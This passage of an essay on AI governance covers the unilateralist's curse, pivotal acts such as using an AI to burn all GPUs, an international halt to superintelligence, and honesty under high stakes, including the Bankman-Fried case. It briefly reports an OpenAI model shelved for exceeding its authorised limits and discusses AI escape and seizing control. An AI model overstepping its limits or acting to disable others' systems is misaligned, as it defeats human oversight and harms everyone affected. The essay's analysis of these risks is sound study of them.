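The embedded evaluators could matter more than the rest of the essay, because they would give outsiders something they now lack. How much they matter depends on their access and independence. An evaluator who can see training runs as they happen and publish without permission would make it damaging for the company to break a promise, while one the company can remove after an unwelcome report would be more like a consultant.

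### Drift or reasonable adjustment?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened some of the promises they made when they had less to lose. One way to test for drift is to check whether every change loosens a rule, since a company that is honestly learning should sometimes find that a rule was too weak. Both companies have tightened their security rules as their models became more dangerous. But on the questions that most affect their growth, how much investors may earn and when the company must stop, the important changes have given the companies more freedom.

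That is suspicious but not conclusive, because outside conditions also moved in one direction, as competitors multiplied and computers for training became more expensive. A company with perfectly stable values might have made the same changes for those reasons. Michels's party officials could have made a similar argument, and they might sometimes have been right that the party couldn't help the workers unless it survived.

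It helps to ask who agreed to a change and what they stood to gain. The clearest case is OpenAI's 2024 plan to end the non-profit's control. Its investors favoured the plan, and it failed because officials with no shares in the company objected. Anthropic's rules require its board to approve changes to the scaling policy and consult the trust. A published opinion from the trustees on version 3.0 would therefore be more useful than another explanation from the company, especially if they were free to say they disagreed.

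The companies' explanations also lead to predictions. If competition is what stops Anthropic from pausing, it should pause for inadequate safeguards once it has a significant lead, and it should say in advance how large a lead that is. If it gets well ahead and then finds another reason to continue, drift becomes the better explanation. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't stay within its authorised limits. Readers can check that explanation by seeing whether a later release has passed the same tests, or whether OpenAI has changed them because a rival released something first.

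## When may one group act alone on a risk that everyone faces?

OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors each decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Even if power had corrupted none of them and they all wanted only the common good, together they would still take too many dangerous steps, because a single company that underestimates a danger can expose everyone to it.

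Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever any one of several parties can do something that affects all the others. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia in 1859 for hunting, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once he acted. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, give a more recent case, in which one team synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published the genome, although other researchers might have held back because of biosecurity concerns.

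Bostrom and colleagues also mention Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later left Los Alamos. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, and Bostrom and colleagues say this started the British bomb project. Historians usually give more of the credit to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940. If several physicists were reaching the same idea, Rotblat could not have kept it secret for long by staying silent.

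### Why good intentions are not enough

Suppose N groups can each take an action that has the same true value V whoever takes it, where V is negative if the action does harm. Each group estimates V with a random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is no larger than x. A single group will mistake a harmful action for a good one with probability

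p = 1 − F(−V),

and if the errors are independent, at least one of the N groups will do so with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each group has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 41% with five groups, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and its estimate tends to be further from the truth when there are more groups. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish and the groups are not too optimistic on average.

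Good actions don't have the same problem. If each of five groups has a 10% chance of mistaking a good action for a bad one, all five will make that mistake only once in 100,000 times.

### How groups can lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the excess. They suggest several ways to do this.

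One option is for the groups to pool their evidence and talk. But people often still disagree after sharing everything they know, and sometimes sharing is itself dangerous, as it would be if scientists had accidentally made an airborne form of HIV.

A group that can't consult the others can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking when its decision would make a difference. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* applies a result from game theory to this question. The group's choice matters only if every other group has decided against acting, because otherwise somebody will act anyway. Those decisions are evidence that the action is a bad idea. So if everyone else were following their first impressions, a rational group would be more cautious than they are.

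Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each group should be when the true values of possible actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and the groups' errors vary by the same amount. Two groups should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four groups only if it is above 1. If an action's true value is −1, at least one of four groups will take it about half the time if they act on any positive estimate. With the higher threshold, a group acts only if it overestimates the value by more than 2, and the chance that any of the four does so is about 9%. The higher threshold also means that an action worth +1 happens 94% of the time instead of almost always.

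The groups can also keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide. Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, imagine how it would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines.

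The choice of rule makes a large difference. These figures are for five groups that each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging an action, whether the action is good or harmful.

| Who decides | Harmful action goes ahead | Good action doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any group can act alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen group | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Every group must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

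If every group must agree, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic group decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can likewise veto its resolutions, though they often do so out of national interest and not because they have misjudged the common good. Someone who can block a useful treaty alone therefore has as much reason to doubt their own judgement as a company that can release a dangerous model alone.

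A majority vote looks best in the table, but the groups have to settle who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting the vote to groups able to take the action can skew the result, since it excludes those that never developed the ability because they thought the action was wrong. For example, a vote among frontier AI developers on whether to continue would leave out everyone who had refused, on safety grounds, to build such systems. A vote among all the people affected would avoid this, though it raises questions of legitimacy as well as accuracy.

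### When everyone makes the same mistake

The figures above assume independent errors, but groups that work on the same risk often read the same arguments and hire one another's staff. Suppose that with probability c all the groups share a single judgement, right or wrong, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance that someone takes the harmful action is then

P = 0.1c + (1 − c)(1 − 0.9^N).

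With five groups and c at one half, this is 25% instead of 41%. Shared errors weaken the curse because five groups that always agree are no more likely to go wrong than one. They also make majority voting less effective, raising the chance that a majority votes for the harmful action from 0.9% to 5.4%. A company that consults four others and finds they all agree learns much less if all five recruited from the same few programmes.

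A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argued that a vote is useful only if the voters think for themselves, and that pressure to conform discourages this. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is easier to do in a field where people don't lose grants for disagreeing with the majority.

### The case for mavericks

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who acted without permission have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged other doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might well be worse off today if people had always followed their principle, but they add that we may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. They also suggest that people in the past were too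 deferential for unrelated reasons, so the curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of independence.

In an earlier version of their paper, the 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas offer another reply, suggesting that history may contain fewer separate tests than it seems to. Thousands of innovators all bet that science and new technology would turn out well. If their fortunes depended on the same underlying facts, they were in effect making one large bet, and one win is little evidence of whether the next bet is wise.

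The model assumes that everyone wants the same thing, so it also doesn't fit many of the famous mavericks. Tubman and slave owners, for example, had different goals. The curse applies best to people who share a goal but differ in their estimates, such as several organisations that all want to reduce the risk from AI.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions already deal with the curse in much of ordinary life. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. Entrepreneurs should often try ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

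### The pivotal act

The hardest case for the principle of conformity is a pivotal act, meaning a single action that ends a period of extreme risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example is an advanced AI burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power such an act would require.

The argument for a pivotal act starts from the danger that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers are extremely careful. If the first group to build it safely lets everyone else continue, somebody will eventually build it unsafely, so the first group should use its AI to shut the others down. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote in 2022 that he had heard this argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. He agreed about the danger but not the conclusion, because the group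 that builds AGI doesn't have to be the one that stops the others. Before building AGI, the group will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who could then help to bring in regulation.

Critch's main concern was the harm such a plan does before anyone carries it out. A company that means to shut down its rivals by force has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and who will find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith. As the company grows and its staff no longer all know each other, they will start to distrust colleagues who sound too much like outsiders. If they build a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Employees who leave will spread news of the plan, giving rivals good reason to hurry and perhaps to fear for their own safety.

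He thought that humanity should develop the ability to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example to stop an AI that had escaped onto the internet, but that AI developers should not be the ones planning to use it.

Critch then recommended aiming for "pivotal outcomes", which many institutions and countries would bring about in small steps, without anyone changing the whole world at once. One possibility was a sort of immune system for AI, made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment running a rogue AI.

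Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused to take part. He wrote that he had chosen the example of burning GPUs to be frank that plans of this kind are frightening. A vague plan sounds less frightening, but nobody can tell whether it is until its supporters give the details.

The demand is fair, but pivotal acts do badly on the same test. One sceptic asked what the group would do the day after it destroyed the GPUs. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. To make the act last, the group would have to be able to defeat the world's armies and then either govern permanently or keep persuading governments to obey it, so this would not be the single act its supporters describe. An AI that could do all this safely might be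 at least as hard to build as one that nobody needed to restrain.

Another critic of Critch doubted that governments would ever do the job. Governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists had shown how frightening the results could be and there were many proposals. This critic thought a group acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for the hostility it would provoke. Critch answered that the critic was still judging the act separately from the intention behind it. Neither gave an estimate that would let a reader compare the two plans.

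### Is AI an exception to the rules?

Some of the dispute was about heroism in general. One critic of pivotal acts compared AI safety to running a nuclear power plant, where brave firefighters can occasionally prevent a disaster but most of the safety comes from many layers of unheroic-looking protection. A defender answered that AGI is new and has its own causes and effects, and that if it really is an exception to the rule against heroics, people who rely on the rule will get no warning and will die.

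The same defender distinguished a project that is unlikely to cause a disaster from a project that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. If a careful group holds back and a careless group then destroys the world, the careful group was safe only in the first sense.

This is a weakness of any general rule, but groups that follow their own judgement will also see exceptions where there are none. Suppose that one alarming situation in twenty requires a group to act alone, and that each of five groups again has a 10% chance of misjudging it either way. At least one group will almost certainly act in a real emergency, but at least one will also act in 41% of the other cases. Only about 11% of the cases in which a group acts would then be real emergencies. Letting each group decide would be better than forbidding them all to act only if missing an emergency were more than about eight times as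 bad as a false alarm.

If half of the alarming situations are real emergencies, 71% of the acts are justified, and banning them looks reckless. People who think disaster is nearly certain by default will therefore find pivotal acts much more attractive. But missing an emergency may not be much worse here than acting on a false alarm, because a group that wrongly trusts its AI to carry out a pivotal act could cause the catastrophe it wanted to prevent.

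As a middle course, one commenter proposed that nobody should set up a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but that a good person who happens to end up with an AI capable of one should probably use it. The commenter thought the group could weigh the danger that its AI was unsafe against the danger of waiting, and asked why groups should be systematically biased in doing so. But because of the unilateralist's curse, the group that acts will tend to be the one that trusts its AI too much, even if the typical group judges its AI correctly.

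### Did MIRI want the power for itself?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has done more than any other organisation to spread the idea of a pivotal act. When Richard Ngo argued in 2024 that people in AI safety seek power, his readers disagreed about whether MIRI was an example. One said that using AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI is a power grab by any normal standard. This reader argued that it would begin as something like terrorism and might soon have to become an insurrection, since the government would surely try to take control of the AI.

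MIRI's defenders answered that it had only discussed what somebody with a powerful AI ought to do, and that asking the American government or even an AI company to take such a step would not put MIRI in charge of anything. Others remembered that in its early years, around 2004, the organisation had talked about building and launching the AI itself. They suspected it would still do so if it could, because Yudkowsky thinks governments are incompetent and AI companies are reckless. One defender said that judging MIRI by its early plans was like using a person's school essays to predict how they would behave as president.

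There is good evidence that MIRI's plans changed, but hardly any about what it would do with a power it has never had. Ngo thought the argument missed his point that outsiders resist a group that gathers power, whatever the group plans to do with it.

Asking a government to act differs from acting alone because the government can refuse, and others can challenge its decision in court or at an election. The adviser doesn't need a secret project or a hostile staff, so most of the harms that Critch describes do not arise. But if the request succeeds, somebody will hold the power, and the adviser shares responsibility for that. Ngo made this complaint about MIRI, saying that it now promoted policies that would strongly centralise power. A request to one government also doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse between countries, since the government most confident in its own judgement may be the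 first to act.

### An international halt

MIRI's staff have since described a version of this policy in detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

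The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations. Several existing models exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

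Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10^24 operations today would need only about 10^22 after a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring a run that small. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered ordinary home computers. To avoid that, the agreement would stop the research and keep track of the people able to do it, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

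A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then possibly other measures to disrupt its work. This largely answers Yudkowsky's questions about who would monitor compliance and what they would do to those who refused, and the details support his warning that such plans are frightening. The agreement has the same aim as a pivotal act and ultimately relies on force, but governments would negotiate it openly and could begin with milder steps such as sharing information. They could also stop partway if it went badly, which would be hard after burning every GPU. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

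They also concede that a government could abuse its new powers, since central control of AI computing, monitoring of training and surveillance of researchers would all be useful to an authoritarian state. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and their rule could become permanent. A halt would leave time to set up institutions to prevent this. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research, and that shared control, narrow powers and openness would reduce the risk of abuse.

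The comparison depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn how to in time. If they are right, the halt protects people more from extinction than from tyranny. If they are wrong about the danger, the halt would bring too little benefit to justify the serious drawbacks of the new powers.

How the halt would end also matters, since it could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and governments can control misuse, but they leave the exact conditions open. The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and others might join later. If each member could block a change, the most pessimistic one, or the one that benefited most from the new powers, could keep the halt in place long after it had served its purpose.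 Temporary emergency powers can produce lock-in this way even if nobody planned it.

### Who would control the future?

A pivotal act or a halt could prevent a catastrophe and still leave a few people with lasting control over everyone else. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* examines what leads well-meaning people towards this. He begins with the blogger Scott Alexander, who feared that unrestrained competition would destroy everything people care about, because whoever gives up other values for power tends to win. Alexander wanted a single authority over the universe to protect human values, although he knew that central control risks another Stalin. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky often seems willing to run the same risk, since anyone able to burn all the GPUs would also have the power to do many other things.

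Carlsmith shares much of Yudkowsky's worry about AI and doesn't say which risks of tyranny are worth taking. He is more interested in a way of thinking that makes those risks look small. Someone who sees people and AI systems only as sets of values competing for power will find little wrong with seeking power unless the wrong values win. The usual reason for letting a wiser person govern also seems to disappear, because in the future they imagine, anyone could use technology to become as wise as they liked. The only remaining question would be whose values should rule, and nearly everyone trusts their own values.

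People who reason this way condemn an AI for wanting to control the universe while hoping that they or someone like them will control it. Carlsmith points out that traditions such as individual rights and checks and balances grew partly out of bitter experience with rulers who were sure of their own goodness. If a few people permanently set the world's values, they would also make their own mistakes permanent, and nobody would have the power to correct those mistakes.

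Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued in 2025 for a dynamic society instead of central control. She borrowed the idea from the writer Virginia Postrel, who contrasts people who want to steer society towards one planned future with people who trust experiment, competition and criticism to find better ones. Toner was uneasy that so many ideas in AI safety belong on the side of control, such as restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers. The case for experiment requires only that people can try different values and institutions and abandon those that fail, so nobody has to know in advance which are best.

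Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, looks for outcomes that nearly everyone would prefer to the present. He calls such an outcome "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. Drexler argues that AI could create so much wealth that a share of it would be worth far more than anything people could win by fighting over what exists today.

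An invented example shows why this might discourage a struggle for control. Two powers have one unit of resources each, and cooperation on AI would raise the total to 2,000. Suppose each power's satisfaction grows with the logarithm (to base 10) of its resources. An equal split gives each power 1,000 units and a gain of 3, while taking everything gives a gain of 3.3. If a failed attempt to take everything leaves a power with only its original unit, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 91%.

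The result depends heavily on the assumption that value is logarithmic. For someone who values every unit equally, the attempt is worthwhile at a little under a 50% chance of success. Carlsmith likewise says that agents whose needs are soon satisfied have much less to gain from a struggle for power. Vaintrob noted that people who want to do as much good as possible are not so easily satisfied. Drexler's bargain may therefore satisfy ordinary governments and companies more easily than the altruists who think they know the best use for the whole universe.

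The obvious objection to Toner is that a dynamic society learns from its mistakes, but it could not learn from an AI experiment that killed everyone. Toner accepts that an AI that took control from humanity would end experiment and choice, so people who value dynamism have their own reason to want AI to be safe. But she argues that a system of control strong enough to rule out every dangerous project could also end experiment and choice. She wants people in AI safety to treat that as a serious drawback and to put more effort into protections that don't need a central authority. To guard against misuse, for example, she has suggested strengthening society's defences in the time between a dangerous AI ability first appearing at a leading company and spreading to everyone else.

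Scher and colleagues think defences will sometimes come too late. A biological weapon may cost much less to make than to stop, and even if defences eventually succeed, attackers may first have a period in which little can stop them. Toner's approach works if society can adapt faster than the danger spreads. If a new vaccine takes a year and other developers can copy the dangerous ability in six months, somebody has to delay them by another six months for the vaccine to be ready in time.

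## Why keep to honesty and cooperation when the stakes are very high?

A campaigner who believes that a six-month delay could prevent human extinction may wonder why she shouldn't lie to get it. If a false story would persuade a minister to act, refusing to tell it seems to put her clean conscience above billions of lives. People made the same argument about politics long before anyone worried about AI.

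### The case for dirty hands

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, given in Munich in January 1919 during a revolution, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction from an ethic of responsibility. People who follow the first do what is right and leave the results to God, while people who follow the second answer for the results they could have foreseen. One of his examples was the honesty of some Germans who, out of a strict duty of truthfulness, had published documents that blamed their own country for the First World War. Weber thought this stirred up passions that hid the truth, and he wanted impartial investigators to examine the evidence from every side.

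Weber tied the ethic of responsibility to politics because politics ultimately relies on force. He thought good ends often require morally doubtful means, and that no ethical theory can tell a leader exactly when the end justifies them. A leader who uses such means has to accept responsibility for the consequences, including the effect on her own character, and can't blame them on other people's stupidity. Weber also admired leaders who at some point refuse to go further. He distrusted people who preach against violence and then call for one last violent act to end all violence, an act that sounds a lot like a pivotal act.

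The philosopher Michael Walzer discussed this problem in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). In his main example, rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around a capital, and the country's new leader, who believes torture is wrong, orders the torture of a captured rebel who may know where the bombs are. Walzer thought the leader might be right to give the order and still be guilty of a crime, and that private remorse would not make up for it. He preferred the example of the Russian assassins in Albert Camus's play, who kill an official and then accept execution, though he admitted that usually nobody is in a position to punish a leader.

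In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer allowed the deliberate killing of innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and horrifying and there is no other way to meet it. He thought Britain's bombing of German cities might have passed this test while Britain fought almost alone and had no other means of striking back. The bombing no longer passed the test once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war, but it continued, and most of the civilians it killed died in those later years.

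People who fear extinction can claim a danger worse than any that Weber or Walzer had in mind, but they will find it harder to show that the danger is imminent and that only a lie can avert it. Walzer also requires a leader who claims his exception to face judgement afterwards. A campaigner who deceives a minister and means to keep it secret forever does not meet that requirement.

### What a lie costs other people

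Many people who work on large risks care mainly about results, so telling them that lying is wrong in itself won't persuade them. But someone who thinks that results determine which acts are right can still refuse to work out the results of each lie, because people tend to get that calculation wrong in their own favour.

People who set aside honesty or cooperation because the stakes are high tend to miss the cost to their colleagues. Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt (2017) define considerate conduct as treating people in personal dealings much as they would like to be treated, which includes being honest, reliable and friendly. Its direct benefits are usually small, but its indirect benefits are larger because it builds a person's reputation and makes others more willing to trust and cooperate with them. When someone acts as a member of a community, their conduct also affects how much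 members trust each other and what outsiders think of the whole community.

Suppose a fundraiser can do 10 units of good by leaving out bad news about her charity. If donors find out, they will trust the whole field a little less, and each of its 1,000 members will lose 0.02 units, for a total of 20. The omission is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. If the field grows to 5,000 people, the possible loss rises to 100, and the chance of discovery has to be below 10%. The fundraiser's own loss is only 0.02 in either case, so she can easily overlook the harm.

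Schubert and his co-authors accept that people can be too considerate. Campaigners sometimes have to bother people to get a neglected problem noticed. It can also make sense to be less friendly to somebody who behaves badly, but not less honest, because others will take dishonesty as a sign of how a person generally behaves. They also see being considerate as a way to build capacity, since it makes later work easier. That makes it less valuable to anyone who thinks only the next few years matter, for example because they expect dangerous AI in 2028.

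Another weakness, which they don't discuss, is that a community worried about its reputation has a reason to behave well but also a reason to conceal its members' bad behaviour. Concealment protects everyone's reputation for a while but makes the eventual damage worse.

### Choosing as if others could see

Paul Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, made a related argument in *Integrity for Consequentialists* (2016). People decide whether to work with someone partly by predicting how she will behave. When she considers breaking a promise, she should therefore take into account what would have happened if others had expected her to. They might never have relied on the promise, so she would have had nothing to gain by breaking it.

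Whether a group gains by breaking its word depends on how many of its partners can predict that it will. In an invented example, each deal is worth 10 to the group, and in one deal out of ten it could gain an extra 50 by breaking its word. If it always keeps its word, it averages 10 per deal. If it breaks its word at every such chance, it averages 15 with partners who trust it and nothing with partners who predict this and refuse to deal. If a share d of partners predict it, the group's average is 15 × (1 − d), so keeping its word is better when d is above a third.

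A group might value the gain from breaking a promise at 5,000 because it thinks doing so could prevent a catastrophe. Honesty is then the better policy only if more than 98% of partners would detect the group's dishonesty, so the argument for honesty seems weakest when the stakes are highest. However, trust may also be worth more in such cases. If the deals are agreements between AI companies or governments to slow down, and each is worth 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold drops back to a third. The 5,000 is also an estimate by the group that wants to break its promise, so the unilateralist's curse applies to lies as well.

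Christiano's argument is weakest when the people affected can't predict what someone will do or can't respond to it. A stranger who meets someone only once may be unable to tell whether that person is honest, and future generations can't refuse to deal with anyone. Someone who cares only about results needs another reason to treat these people fairly.

### The danger of maximising

Holden Karnofsky warned in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (September 2022) that effective altruists don't agree on what "good" means and can't measure it reliably. Someone who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else for small improvements in it. If the goal is slightly wrong, those sacrifices can do more harm than the whole effort does good.

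Suppose a campaign can put any share x of its effort into one goal, from 0 to 1. Its progress on the goal is 100 × (1 − (1 − x)²), which grows more slowly as the best opportunities run out. The harm to other things that matter is 60x⁸, which is tiny at first and then climbs steeply. At x = 0.8 the campaign makes 96 units of progress and does about 10 units of harm. At x = 1 the figures are 100 and 60. The last fifth of the effort therefore adds only 4 units of progress and about 50 units of harm, but a campaign that measures only progress will still make it.

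Nearly every moral view counts human extinction as terrible, so doubts about what is good give little reason to try less hard to prevent it. They give more reason to be careful about methods, because many of the same views forbid lying and stealing even for a good cause.

Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, apparently replying to Karnofsky's essay, agreed that integrity is extremely important but thought the strongest pressure on effective altruists is towards moderation. Most people want to be liked and live normal lives. They grew up with common-sense morality, and they don't want to embarrass their colleagues by seeming weird. Being badly wrong is harder to excuse when everybody else was right. She agreed that people should guard against bad maximising, but feared that these pressures could make them forget what is valuable about trying to do the most good. She also suggested that uncertainty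 might be what keeps effective altruism safe, because people who aren't sure what is good hedge their bets and try not to alienate those who could help them find out.

Koehler is probably right that the typical person is too cautious. But the same community can contain a few people who aren't cautious enough, and one person with billions of dollars can do more damage than thousands of timid colleagues can prevent. Advice to be bolder may suit most readers and still be dangerous if the boldest take it most seriously.

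### How choices change the chooser

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that an important result of any decision is its effect on the person who makes it, which the arguments so far leave out. Someone who tells a useful lie gets some practice at lying, has a secret to protect, and finds it a little easier to see herself as someone who lies for good reasons. She then makes her next decision as a slightly different person. Kulveit saw this as a way for people who care about results to make sense of virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses and forms.

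If a person has a 2% chance of lying to colleagues in any month, and each lie doubles that chance, five lies raise it to 64%. She may have had a good reason for every lie, but if she weighed each one separately, she would not see how likely she was becoming to lie again.

Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strong the effect is. Bendahan's experiments on power were too short to show how habits form over years. Some people keep their deceptions in one part of their lives, as poker players and undercover police officers try to. The argument also has little force against a single lie told at the very end of a career or just before a catastrophe, because the liar's character would hardly matter afterwards, though people rarely know in advance that a lie will be their last.

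### Trading with people who disagree

Groups with different values can often achieve more by cooperating than by fighting. The philosopher Toby Ord called this "moral trade" in a 2015 paper. Suppose two donors plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a referendum campaign. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. If each thinks a malaria charity does 60% as much good per dollar as their own side, they can both give to the charity instead. Each donor would then value the combined $2,000 as much as $1,200 for their own side.

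People worried about extinction could make a similar bargain with people worried about jobs, surveillance or cyberattacks by supporting each other's bills. Transformer reports that people in AI safety have been afraid to do this in case the more familiar concerns pushed extinction risk out of legislation, but argues that these concerns could instead get it onto the agenda. That would be a trade only if each side got something it wanted. If one side used the other's issue to win votes and then dropped it, the other side would have good reason to refuse next time.

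Moral trade depends on honesty because each side has to know what the other would have done without a deal. A donor who never meant to give to the referendum campaign could pretend otherwise and gain a concession for nothing. Worse, a group could adopt a harmful position so that others would pay it to stop. Trade also fails when one side has nothing to offer, or when one side sees no need to bargain because it expects to win outright, as might a company that expects to build superintelligence first.

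### Bankman-Fried's bets

Sam Bankman-Fried is the obvious test of these arguments, because he said he was making money to give it away. In a podcast interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play it repeatedly. When Cowen suggested this would end with nothing left, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead end with something enormously valuable.

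Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything survives all ten is about 0.1%. A group that postpones direct work forever faces the same problem.

Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, pleaded guilty and testified against him. According to the transcript in Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*, he described himself to her as "truly risk neutral", meaning he was comfortable with any risk that had positive expected value. That attitude makes some sense for an altruist if the millionth dollar does as much good as the first, but it assumes that a collapse only takes the donor back to zero. A large donor's collapse also harms organisations that planned around the money and damages other people's reputations.

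Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried didn't think rules like "don't lie" or "don't steal" fitted his utilitarian ethics. Katersky (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*, quotes her saying that his view "made me more willing to do things like lie or steal over time". She later sent lenders false balance sheets, and didn't think she would have believed this of herself when she started at Alameda. This is the process Kulveit described, although Ellison was a cooperating witness and had a reason to stress Bankman-Fried's influence over her.

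### What the courts found

In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. FTX's customers lost more than $8 billion, its investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried had lied under oath at least three times, including when he claimed he had not known until autumn 2022 that Alameda had spent customers' deposits.

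Bankman-Fried argued that FTX had enough assets to repay everybody and had only run short of cash. Some of those assets did very well. Alameda had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and selling that stake helped repay customers. But White reports in *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* that Kaplan answered that a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins doesn't deserve a shorter sentence for paying it back.

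The appeal court agreed and unanimously upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. It held that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it (ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the passage). In September he asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction and the forfeiture. According to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), the Court should decide later this year whether to hear the case. He has also asked President Trump for a pardon.

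The rulings concern the law, but they also suggest that his calculations left out consent. Someone risking his own money can choose which odds to accept, but FTX's customers hadn't agreed to bet on Anthropic, and he told them their money was safe.

The people he funded hadn't agreed to the bet either. The staff of the FTX Future Fund, his main fund for work on long-term risks, resigned in November 2022 and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Charities that had received money faced claims from the bankruptcy estate. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the same amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Other groups lost nothing directly but had to explain a connection they had once been glad to mention. Five years earlier, Schubert and his co-authors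 had warned that callous behaviour by effective altruists could discredit the idea of judging charity by its results.

### Was it the reasoning, the man or the oversight?

The case against Sam Bankman-Fried's reasoning is that he seems to have done what he said he would. Judge Kaplan described him as willing to toss a coin for the survival of civilisation if the odds were very slightly favourable. His lawyer told the court that he made decisions based on maths, not out of malice. The prosecutor replied that Bankman-Fried would commit the crime again if the maths seemed to justify it.

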